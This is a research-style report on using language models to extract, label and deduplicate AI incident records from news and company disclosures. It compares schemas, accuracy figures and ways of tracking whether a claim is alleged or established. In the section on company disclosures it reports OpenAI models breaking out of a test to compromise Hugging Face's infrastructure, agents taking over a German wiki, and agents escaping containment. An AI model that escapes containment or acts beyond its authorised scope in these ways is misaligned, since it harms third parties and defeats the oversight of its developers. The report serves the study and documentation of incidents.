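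Simple automatic rules agreed with three human reviewers on 60–71% of 378 items, and the strictest rule missed 40% of the matches the reviewers accepted. A language model acting as judge agreed with them 86% of the time. This may not hold for other subjects, since Hakim and Song cite a biomedical study in which such judges were less than 50% accurate.

This also complicates the comparison between short and long texts. The 0.88 precision on 106-word paragraphs comes from a system called LLM-TIKG, whose paper doesn't give the similarity threshold it used, so some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.76 could come from more generous scoring. The precision of another system, CTIKG, fell from a published 0.92 to 0.51 when Hakim and Song scored it by the rule they used for their own program.

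### Cloud companies' own reports

Company disclosures might be easier to process than reports by outsiders, because they tend to follow the company's own format and cover one event each. For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports of outages and other faults at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud between 2016 and 2024. Two researchers independently labelled 460 of them, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

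The six models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku (both 2024), and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all 2025). For the fields below, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the human label exactly. The table shows the range of scores across the six models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Field | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
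| Service name | 100% | 53–67% | 86–90% |
| Location | 96–99% | 64–71% | Not tested |
| Start time | 91–96% | 95–100% | 37–55% |
| End time | 86–89% | 94–97% | 44–88% |
| Time zone | 98–99% | 96–99% | 74–89% |
| Service category | 68–91% | 59–67% | 41–68% |
| Root-cause category | Not tested | 63–74% | Not tested |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 75–95%, depending on the cloud provider. These figures are averages across fields for the best combinations of model and prompt, which reached 95% on AWS, 81% on Azure and 77% on Google Cloud. The worst combinations scored 76%, 64% and 56%.

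AWS reports are the shortest, averaging 151 words, compared with 575 for Azure and 533 for Google Cloud. They also seem to put key facts in predictable places. For example, one that Chu and colleagues reproduce is titled "Amazon CloudWatch (Ireland)", which gives both the service and the location. But length and layout don't make every field harder to extract. In Azure's long reports, the models extracted start times almost perfectly but got the service name wrong at least a third of the time.

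Exact matching probably explains some of the errors. For example, the report titled "Ireland" also calls the region "EU-WEST-1", and a model that returned the code would be marked wrong if the human label was "Ireland". Two worked examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on AWS locations from 48% to 97%, perhaps largely because they showed the model which form the researchers wanted. A database could easily reconcile such differences with a table of equivalent names.

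Examples were less useful for categories, where the model has to interpret the event instead of copying a phrase. Adding examples cut GPT-4o's accuracy on AWS service categories from 90% to 68%. Classifying root causes was also difficult, and Chu and colleagues could test it only on Azure because the other two companies don't publish detailed causes.

Explaining a cause in words is harder still, and automatic scores can miss the errors. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could work out the causes of cloud incidents from limited information. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic, stopped users from uploading files. The model correctly identified file uploads as the affected function but attributed the failure to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. Such an answer can still get a high score for word overlap because it repeats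 terms like "file upload" and "users" from the correct explanation.

Models are also better at copying details from security reports than at interpreting them. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), GPT-4o and o3-mini (2025) extracted technical indicators of an attack, such as internet addresses, with a precision of about 0.82–0.85. Their scores were mostly below 0.35 for matching the attacker's behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

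Extraction is more accurate when the categories are broader. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) tests a language-model system on 105 expert-labelled reports. The system identified specific techniques with 19% precision and 46% recall. Grouping the techniques into broader tactics raised precision to 51% and recall to 74%. An incident database can likewise use less detailed labels to reduce the number of wrong ones.

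### Which results may be out of date?

The models that Mezzi and colleagues tested are now two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. Some of the lowest scores in the cloud study are also out of date. GPT-3.5 found the right end time in only 32–44% of Google Cloud reports, depending on the prompt, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 85–88%.

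Newer or more expensive models don't always score higher. On Azure, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, almost three percentage points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Hakim and Song tested several models with the same extraction process, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.51 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, reached 0.42. The difference may partly reflect how closely the style of each model's output matches the reference labels. A more capable model can score lower because it finds true relations that the labellers left out, or words relations differently.

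Recent models also struggle with raw technical records. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, on records of malware runs and staged attacks. The models separated malicious from normal activity better than fixed rules did, but recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence. Extracting facts from a written report is a different task, so these results provide little evidence about accuracy on news stories, but they are relevant to any company that wants to produce disclosures automatically from its own logs.

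Confusing background with the main event is the weakness with the best evidence of persisting. All the 2026 models that Qian tested did this, and GPT-6.1-Sol's average F1 for hacking groups, 0.68, was almost the same as that of the much cheaper DeepSeek. However, Qian tested the instruction to return only the main entities on just the two cheaper models. It raised their scores for hacking groups by 0.11 and 0.17, so GPT-6.1-Sol might also have done considerably better with it.

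## What changes when the reports are about AI failures?

Security companies' reports usually cite a software flaw by its CVE number, so a program can match reports of the same flaw by comparing these numbers. Many also give ATT&CK codes for the attackers' techniques. Turri (2026) points out in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that cybersecurity also has reporting requirements meant to produce first-hand, validated data. Accounts of AI failures come mostly from journalists, who have no shared codes to cite and often rely on what one of the parties told them.

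| | Security company's report | News story about an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | CVE number | Description in everyday words |
| Method | ATT&CK code, or behaviour that an analyst can map to one | No shared code |
| Product | Name and affected versions | Often a brand name, or just "an AI tool" |
| Parties | Attacker and victim | Developer, deployer, user and harmed party |
| Question about cause | How did the attackers get in? | Would the harm have happened without the AI? |

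The gap is narrower for ordinary news stories about hacks, which may not mention a CVE number either.

AIID took the CVE list as one of its models, but a CVE number identifies a flaw and an AIID number identifies an event. If the same fault makes two cars crash, each crash gets its own AIID number, and no code links the two to the fault. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, argued that AI failures tend to be specific to one system and its setting, whereas problems in older fields typically come from faulty components that many systems share. That argument is weaker now that so many products run on the same few language models.

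### Four parties instead of two

An AI incident can involve a developer who built the system, a deployer who put it into use, a user who operated it and someone who was harmed. One party may fill several of these roles. Amazon both developed and deployed its warehouse robot, and a driver who crashes while using driver-assistance software is both the user and a harmed party. In voice-cloning fraud, the user causes the harm.

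The kind of rule that Takko and colleagues used to find attackers and victims doesn't work for reports about AI failures. In the sentence "Police arrested a man after software wrongly matched his face," a rule that treats the subject of "arrested" as the attacker would pick the police. The software appears only in the subordinate clause, and its developer isn't mentioned.

The deployer is especially hard to identify. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues had a language model label 9,001 AI incidents and a smaller one independently label a tenth of them. Across three runs, the kappa for agreement between the two models was 0.86–0.92 on the developer but only 0.66–0.84 on the deployer. The definition of deployer is probably part of the reason. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, AIID listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers. The EU's AI Act,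 by contrast, does not count people who use an AI system privately as deployers. A graph built from AIID's labels would give Meta and the hackers the same relation to the system, so a risk calculation could wrongly include them as business partners.

Many reports also leave out which model or version failed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple crashes involving the same vehicle models and systems, where the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one cause from another. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the data in AIID and AIM lacks activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used.

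No published study seems to have counted how often AIID's reports omit technical details, but there is a figure for a simpler gap, missing dates. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with company filings, 865 (46%) had no recorded date for when the harm began, so they used the date under which the database listed the incident.

Some proposed forms would collect the missing details. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy for AI security incidents, has fields for the exact model version and for whether its weights derive from an existing model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare reporting forms in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and note that the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents has fields for serial numbers and software and firmware versions. Journalists would rarely have this information, so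 a program that extracts data from news could seldom fill these fields.

### Did the AI cause the harm?

A program has to determine whether the system involved was AI, but reporters use words like "algorithm" and "automated machine" for anything from a simple rule to a neural network. The program then has to determine what part the system played, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out much of the detail.

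*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard form for describing an incident. The form distinguishes six possible links between an AI system and an incident: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. More than one can apply. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous vehicle starts to change lanes because it has detected a collision, but the driver, unaware of the danger, stops it. The paper classes this as human error, although a headline about the same event might well read "self-driving car crashes".

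Often nobody knows whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and Paeth and colleagues warn that the evidence needed to find out may be unobtainable. Even the developer may not have it, because customers can change how a system works and logs may be incomplete or destroyed. The European Commission's template allows for some of this uncertainty by requiring only a likely cause in the initial report and leaving the definitive cause for the final report.

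AIM collects articles about an event for only four days and writes its summary when it adds the event to the database. The OECD acknowledges that AIM is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Official findings about the cause usually take months, so they may never be added to the record they would correct.

### How an allegation turns into a fact

Suppose that on 3 March a car fitted with driver-assistance software hits a cyclist. The cyclist's lawyer blames the software, the carmaker denies it, and a regulator later settles the matter. The plain triple (cyclist, *harmed by*, driver-assistance software) would look the same throughout. A better record keeps each claim with its source, date and status:

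| Claim | Source | Date | Status of the software's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software was steering | Cyclist's lawyer, in a news story | 5 March | Alleged |
| The driver had switched it off | Carmaker's statement | 9 March | Disputed |
| It was on and failed to brake | Regulator's report | 20 November | Established |

A triple has only three slots, so the extra information must be stored another way. One method gives each claim its own node, with edges to the cyclist, the software, the source, the date and the status. Another attaches the source, date and status to the *harmed by* edge as properties. With either method, the program should add new claims without deleting old ones, so users can see what people knew at the time.

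The status applies to a claim, not the whole incident. Nobody in this example disputes that the car hit the cyclist. A June search of the database for harms with an established AI cause would miss the case, while a search that included allegations would find it. Investigators have had less time to examine recent incidents, so a count of established cases will tend to fall in the latest months even if the true rate is steady.

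Existing databases do only part of this. AIID puts the word "alleged" in the names of its fields for developers, deployers and harmed parties, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Because the word applies to every record, it can't separate a rumour from something a court has confirmed. Since 2022 AIID has also had a format for companies' responses. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, modelled it on security industry practice. The carmaker's denial in the example could come from such a response.

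The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, one of those AIID hosts, is more precise. Its annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. But when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, annotators had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

Automatic summaries can remove doubt that was in the original reporting. AIM publishes an AI-written reason for each label, and these reasons can sound like findings. For example, the reason given in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is that malfunction and misuse of the agents "directly led to harm". The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the news in AIM. A program that loaded this reason into a graph without the OECD's warning would record an AI model's interpretation of press coverage as an established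 cause.

### RiskNet's schema

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built an incident dataset from about 683 million news records, mostly in English and Chinese. After a keyword search for AI-related articles, a language model judges whether each one describes an AI risk. If it does, the model fills in 23 fields in the same pass:

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| AI system | Names, types and area of use |
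| Event | Start and end time; country, province and city; main actor and all actors; event type, cause, process and outcome |
| Risk and harm | Description, type and subtype of risk; whether it was realised or potential; type and severity of harm; type and subtype of affected party; risk stage |

This covers much more than a victim and an attacker, but it doesn't record each actor's role. For the bear-repellent incident, Amazon would appear as an actor, with no field to show whether it built the robot, operated it or both. Anyone who wanted "developed by" and "deployed by" edges would have to extract them separately. There is also no dedicated field for a model's version.

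The "realised or potential" field records whether the reported harm has happened or only could happen, not how well supported the claim is, so a disputed injury still counts as realised. RiskNet keeps each article's source, publication time and, where available, web address, so a user can check a claim by hand. Zhang and colleagues warn that the accounts may be incomplete, disputed or still changing, and that users shouldn't use them to make unsupported claims about people or companies.

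To count as an *event-level* report, an article must have a main actor, an identifiable type of incident, a related AI system, and either a time or a place. Zhang and colleagues set aside other articles about AI risk as *discussion-level* and don't use them to build incidents. They want to avoid vague articles that a program could easily attach to the wrong event. The share that passes varies greatly by source:

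| Source | Reports about an AI risk | Event-level reports | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 4,500 | 3,400 | 76% |
| AIAAIC | 4,100 | 2,700 | 66% |
| China News (commercial collection of negative AI news) | 369,000 | 177,000 | 48% |
| CommonCrawl News (open archive) | 390,000 | 80,200 | 21% |

Most of the rejections from the open archive are probably opinion pieces and policy news, which an incident database should leave out. The roughly 2,500 rejections from AIID and AIAAIC are more worrying, because people had already judged those texts relevant to a particular case. Some concern AIAAIC's "controversies", which need not be events, and others failed only because the language model misapplied the conditions. An incident still enters the database if another report about it passes.

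Zhang and colleagues don't list the rejected cases, but the hard cases that Paeth and colleagues describe suggest which kinds might be rejected. AIID's Incident 59 concerns gender bias in Google Translate. The company, system and type of failure are clear, but the bias could affect any user at any time, so a report may not give a date or place. Chatbot errors that reach thousands of people have the same problem. A deepfake by an unknown person may lack a clear main actor, and a story about a wrongful arrest may never name the face-recognition product. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether a generic term like "face-recognition software" would meet the condition.

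A report can also meet the conditions and cover more than one event. One AIID entry concerns a US road-safety investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A report on that investigation could easily include an actor, an incident type, a system and a date, and a program might then count all the crashes as one incident.

### The OECD's form

The OECD's common reporting framework has almost the opposite priorities. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including AIID and AIM, and reduced them to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

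| Information | RiskNet's event-level conditions | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation or other main actor | Required | Optional |
| AI system | Required | Name and version optional |
| How the system relates to the incident | Not required | Required |
| Time and place | At least one required | Both optional |
| Type of harm | Incident type required | Required, along with severity |
| Who is making the report | Not required | Required |

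A person could submit a valid OECD report about gender bias in a translation tool without giving a date, a country or a company, but RiskNet would reject the same text. The OECD wants people to be able to report an incident even if they know little about it, while RiskNet needs details that let software match one article with another. A database could accept reports that meet the OECD's requirements and use RiskNet's conditions only to decide which ones are safe to match automatically. It would still need a status field, because none of the OECD's 29 criteria records whether a claim is alleged, disputed or established. Information about the submitter helps a little, since it shows whether the account comes from the developer, an affected person or someone else.

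### Company disclosures as a source

Developers know which model was running and may have logs of what it did, so their own accounts could fill many of the fields that news stories leave empty. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). Developers also describe some incidents in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents and found 24 incidents with enough detail to include, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

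A system card covers a named model, so the version is easy to fill in. The researchers attributed 13 of the Anthropic incidents to Mythos Preview, seven to Opus 4.7 and one to Opus 4.6. The events themselves are harder to reconstruct, and many incidents were difficult to grade because the public material contained very little information about them.

Incentives affect what companies disclose. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, observes that data on accidents and malfunctions is useful for safety but politically difficult to share because it also bears on product liability. Sharing security incidents is commercially simpler because companies already work together to make their products more secure. Journalists have a different incentive to select and emphasise dramatic failures, which attract more readers than minor ones.

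In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI handled this as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day. In August, OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the incident, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

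The other incident involved OpenAI agents that took over a little-used German-language programming wiki. Researchers, rather than OpenAI, made it public. OpenAI described the incident as "misalignment", meaning the agents behaved in ways their developer did not intend, and said it resembled cases the company had already shared. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case fits neither category neatly. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

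Journalists wrote that the agents "hijacked" the wiki or "went rogue", while OpenAI wrote about misalignment. A program that filters for the language of news stories might overlook a company's account of the same event, and one that looks for "security incident" would miss that account too.

Court documents are often precise about names and dates, but their status varies. A complaint contains one side's allegations, while a judgment may establish some of them. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM, which would help fill in the status field.

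Filings by companies listed on US stock exchanges are the most formal disclosures, because companies can face legal liability for misstatements, but they are among the least useful for reconstructing events. Allmendinger and colleagues searched 18,229 filings and found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). The filings list risks that could matter to investors, usually in general terms. In the filings that announce current events, only 231 of 9,974 passages mentioning AI (2.3%) disclosed a type of AI risk. The researchers also had to record whether each passage described a possible harm, a harm that had happened elsewhere or one the company had experienced, because similar wording can describe all three.

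### The same fields, filled twice

The table below shows some of RiskNet's fields, plus model version and status, filled in from two short texts. One is the opening of Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, about the wiki. The other is Meta's mention of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as a risk in its January 2026 annual filing. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads.

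| Field | News story about the wiki | Meta's filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | OpenAI's agents | AI agents |
| Model version | Empty | Empty |
| Main actor | OpenAI | Meta |
| Event type | Agents hijacked a wiki | Prompt injection, errors and other issues |
| Start | Mid-May | Empty |
| Country | Empty | Empty |
| Outcome | More than 15,000 edits, reportedly | Empty |
| Realised or potential | Realised | Potential |
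| Status | Takeover confirmed by OpenAI; number of edits alleged | Not applicable |

The news story meets RiskNet's conditions because it has a date, an actor, an incident type and a system. The phrase from the filing has neither a time nor a place, so it would count as discussion. That is correct for a warning about the future, but a company's equally general mention of a real failure would also count as discussion.

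The country field is hard to fill in correctly. Engadget calls the site "a German wiki forum", and a program could easily enter Germany, although "German" here refers to the language. For an online event, the country could be where the developer is based, where the servers are or where the affected people live. AIM's summary of earlier breaches by the company's agents, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), places those breaches in the United States without explaining which of these locations it means.

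Language models sometimes fill in a field when the source has no information for it. OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of people and companies under sanctions, uses them to extract names from regulators' notices. Its article *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* describes a model that created an entry for an unnamed suspect, even though the prompt told it to leave such people out, and another case in which a model invented a date and place of birth. Models rarely invented information in Qian's tests on security reports, but they were listing items they had found, and a form with 23 fields gives a model many more blanks to fill. OpenSanctions staff compare every extracted entry with its source before accepting it.

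## How well do language models find and label AI incidents?

AIM and RiskNet use language models to decide which news stories describe an AI incident and to label the ones they keep. The OECD explains how AIM does this but publishes no accuracy figures. RiskNet's developers have tested their system, and several smaller studies have compared models' labels with people's.

### How AIM chooses its entries

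AIM starts with the 1,000 or so clusters of articles a day that Event Registry tags with an AI-related concept such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition". According to the OECD, these go through four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, checks a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards.
2. GPT-4o, a larger model, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
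3. The same two models repeat the process on the full text of each article, and the cluster takes the most common label. For example, if two of three articles come out as hazards, a cluster first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels, including the country, industry, type of harm and severity. It works from only three articles, all from different outlets, which AIM picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country.

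AIM then checks whether the event is already in the database.

Starting with a small model saves money, but the later check on full articles can only remove false entries, so it can't restore clusters the small model wrongly discards. This can happen when a summary leaves out the AI system's role, even if the articles explain it. Labeling incidents from three articles has a similar weakness. If AIM had covered the bear-repellent incident, its three articles could have included the two whose caption says the can fell off a shelf.

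The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many entries this produces, around 10 a day in a table and 30 a day in a note below it. AIM's total grew at about the higher rate during November 2026, so the lower figure may be out of date. The page warns of "various errors and omissions" but gives neither precision nor recall. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

AIM publishes reasons for its labels, so readers can at least spot contradictions. The OECD's list for 9 November 2026 includes a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner about AI-assisted hacking. The summary says the attacks have caused "significant financial fraud", but the entry is labelled a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred yet. Another entry is about a teenager in Sydney who planned a terror attack. The summary says he used ChatGPT, but the reason given for its label lists TikTok's algorithm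 and Telegram's encrypted platform as the AI systems and doesn't mention ChatGPT.

AIM also labels some general stories as incidents, such as a survey in which 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. Mengesha and colleagues call such stories "composite narratives". They searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composite narratives and duplicates. A raw search can therefore return far more matches than there are events, but these figures don't measure AIM's precision because the researchers don't say how many of each they removed.

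### RiskNet's tests

RiskNet's keyword filter uses more than 100 AI-related terms. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 9,561 reports from AIID and AIAAIC, and it kept 9,138, a recall of 95.6%. The test was fairly easy because people had already recognised these reports as being about AI, and stories that mention only "software" are probably more common in the wider news. The filter's main purpose is to reduce the number of articles, and it cut one archive from 674 million to 2.3 million.

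For the language model's decision on whether an article describes an AI risk, Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 0.955 and a recall of 0.972 on 2,000 AI-related articles labelled by people. Their scores for separating event-level reports from general discussion, also on 2,000 articles, imply these counts:

| Type of article | People's count | Model's count | Both agree | Precision | Recall |
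|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-level report | 193 | 163 | 147 | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Discussion of AI risk | 407 | 493 | 386 | 78.3% | 94.8% |
| No AI risk | 1,400 | 1,344 | 1,327 | 98.7% | 94.8% |

The model missed 46 of the 193 event-level reports. It wrongly classified 107 articles as discussion, and at most 73 of those can have come from the "no AI risk" group, so at least 34 were missed event-level reports. In most of the missed reports, therefore, the model detected a risk but not enough detail about the event.

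The counts also suggest that the precision of 0.955 is a mistake. The first two rows together contain 656 articles that the model flagged as describing a risk, and 583 of them did, which gives a precision of 0.889. The recall, 583 out of 600, matches the published 0.972, so both tests probably used the same articles. The figure of 0.955 equals the model's accuracy, which is the share of all 2,000 articles that it sorted correctly into "risk" and "no risk".

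Precision also depends on how common real incidents are in the source. The model accepted 8% of the test articles as event-level reports but only 3.5% of the 2.3 million from the open archive. In the test, it wrongly accepted 16 of the 1,807 articles that were not event-level reports, or 0.9%. At the same rate, it would have wrongly accepted nearly 20,000 articles from the archive, about a quarter of the 80,200 it kept, and precision would be about 75%, compared with 90% in the test. No one has checked whether the error rate is the same in the archive.

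### Which incidents get through?

An event-level report in the general news must pass both the keyword filter and the language model, so its chance of getting through is about 0.956 × 0.762, or 73%. This calculation leaves out the recall of 0.972 because the event-level test already includes reports that the model wrongly labeled "no AI risk".

An incident stays in the database if at least one of its reports survives:

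| Number of reports | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

This again assumes that the program's misses are independent, but reports of the same incident tend to lack the same details. Suppose one incident in ten is a kind whose reports never pass, such as bias in a translation tool with no particular date or place. The average report could still have a 73% chance of passing, but only about 90% of incidents with five reports would have at least one that passes.

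Of RiskNet's 54,386 incidents, 16,197 (30%) have only one report. These may include a large share of the false entries, because a wrongly accepted article often matches no other report and becomes its own incident. If 10% of RiskNet's 264,776 event-level reports are wrong, that is about 26,000 reports, which is more than the number of single-report incidents. Many of the wrong reports would therefore have been grouped with others, and the share of single-report incidents that are false is unknown. Even so, these incidents are a good place to start checking the database by hand.

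### An earlier test on software failures

In *FAIL*, Anandayuvaraj and Tewari (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to build a similar database of software failures, whether or not they involved AI. They searched 11 news outlets for terms such as "software bug" and collected about 122,000 articles from 2010 to 2022. The model classified about 6,500 of these as reports of a failure. The program then removed those with too little detail and grouped the rest into 2,457 incidents, at a cost of about 25 cents per incident.

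In a test on 76 articles, the model accepted all 50 that described a software failure and 11 that didn't, for a recall of 100%, a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.90. However, the true recall may be lower. Relevant articles were so rare that the researchers used the program's own decisions to choose which articles to test, and the sample included only 15 that the model rejected at this step. That is far too few to rule out a 1% error rate among the roughly 115,000 articles it rejected in the full run. At that rate, the model would have missed about 1,150 reports of software failures, and its recall would be about 82%.

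A missed report would often have meant a missed incident, since 81% of the incidents in this database had only one article.

The program also extracted details about each failure, finding at least 90% of the facts that two analysts had recorded about the time, the system, the affected organisation and the impact. It found only 68% of the facts they had recorded about causes outside the software, such as poor management. The analysts also had difficulty with these causes. The facts they recorded independently overlapped by 40%, compared with 100% for the time of the failure.

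### High accuracy can hide poor labels

To test RiskNet's labels, Zhang and colleagues had experts label 2,285 incidents and set aside a fifth of them as a test set. They labelled the full database with a version of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, that they had trained further on the experts' labels. Its scores were:

| Label | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a human or an AI caused the risk | 0.80 | 0.53 |
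| Whether it was intentional | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Whether it arose before or after deployment | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Type of risk (25 subdomains) | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The F1 scores appear to give every category equal weight, however rare it is, which would explain the large gaps between accuracy and F1. If 94 of 100 incidents arose after deployment, four arose before it, and two were labeled "other", a program that always answered "after" would be 94% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.97 for "after" and 0 for the other two categories, an average of 0.32. RiskNet's model scored only slightly higher than that, so its timing labels may be almost useless for finding the rare incidents that arose before deployment. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had slightly lower accuracy on timing but an F1 of 0.58.

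The 93% accuracy on subdomains is even less informative because it covers 25 yes-or-no decisions for each incident, and nearly all the correct answers are "no". If every incident belonged to exactly one subdomain, a program that assigned none would be 96% accurate.

Accuracy was lowest for the risk level label. All five versions Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and further training made little difference. This may be partly because the AI Act assigns risk levels to systems based on their use, not to events based on the damage done. A chatbot with only light legal duties can contribute to someone's death, and reporters covering the death are unlikely to discuss the chatbot's legal category.

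Averages can also hide differences between categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) had three language models vote on which of 20 security risks each of 6,639 incidents involved. Precision was 93% for prompt injection but 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", a narrow category that the models confused with data poisoning. Some categories also overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three of the 20, so even a careful reader could choose any of them.

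The hand checks of precision on individual labels used only entries from security databases. They left out the 342 incidents from AIAAIC, which are the closest to ordinary news.

### A pilot with ten incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels AIID's incidents after human editors have found and grouped the reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which used Claude Sonnet. In one request, the model summarized the incident and assigned risk categories. In a second, it rated the severity of the harm using only a structured list of what had happened, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong labels. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from what a person would give.

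The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a more systematic but very small test. Two experts independently labelled 10 incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each. Eight models labelled the same incidents.

The experts often disagreed before their discussion, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk level. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "minimal" and "unacceptable" risk much more than one between neighbouring levels.

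Several models matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On the AI Act's risk level, however, four of the eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2) had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the final labels less often than chance would predict.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 review the models' reasoning, especially where their answers differed from the experts', and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every type of label. But the team wrote and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the prompt might not work as well on new ones. With only 10 incidents, changing the label on one moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. The team plans to keep a separate set of labelled incidents for future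 checks.

Models also differ in how consistently they label the same incident. Over three runs each, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 69%.

### What does "as good as human agreement" mean?

A note on the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *incident timeline* describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". That is only reassuring if the experts agree well with each other. For a yes-or-no label that splits evenly, a kappa of 0.31 means agreeing on about 66 of 100 incidents, compared with 50 for random answers. A model that only matches that level of agreement can't be relied on to rate the severity of a particular incident.

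The comparison also favours the models, because the pilot compared the experts with each other but compared the models with the labels the experts settled on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes. Suppose two experts each get a yes-or-no label right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 incidents, they will both be right on 64 and both wrong on four, so they agree on 68. If their discussion always resolves the other 32 correctly, the final labels are right for 96 incidents. A model that is right only 70% of the time would match about 68 of those labels, so it would seem as good as the experts even though it made 30 mistakes and each expert made 20.

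Comparing the model with each expert separately is fairer. In this example, the model would have to be right 80% of the time, as the experts are, to agree with either of them on 68 incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with individual people. Their program searches AIID for incidents that fit a precise question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether each incident involves the right subject and the right kind of harm. Three people labelled a sample for a question about injuries involving self-driving cars, and four did so for one about AI chatbots. The average kappas were:

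| Question | Decision | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Self-driving cars | Right harm | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Self-driving cars | Both | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots | Right harm | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chatbots | Both | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The model agreed with people on the combined decision more than people agreed with each other, but it still did much worse at recognising the right harm in the self-driving car cases. Some of this weakness probably doesn't show up in the combined score because the combined decision allows only "yes" or "no", while the separate decisions also allow "can't tell". If a person answers "no" and the model answers "can't tell", they disagree on the separate decision but not on the combined one.

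Mengesha and colleagues describe the exercise as a sanity check, since it involved few people and a single run of one model. They also warn that one person's perfect agreement with the model on chatbots may mean the labels leaked during the rating.

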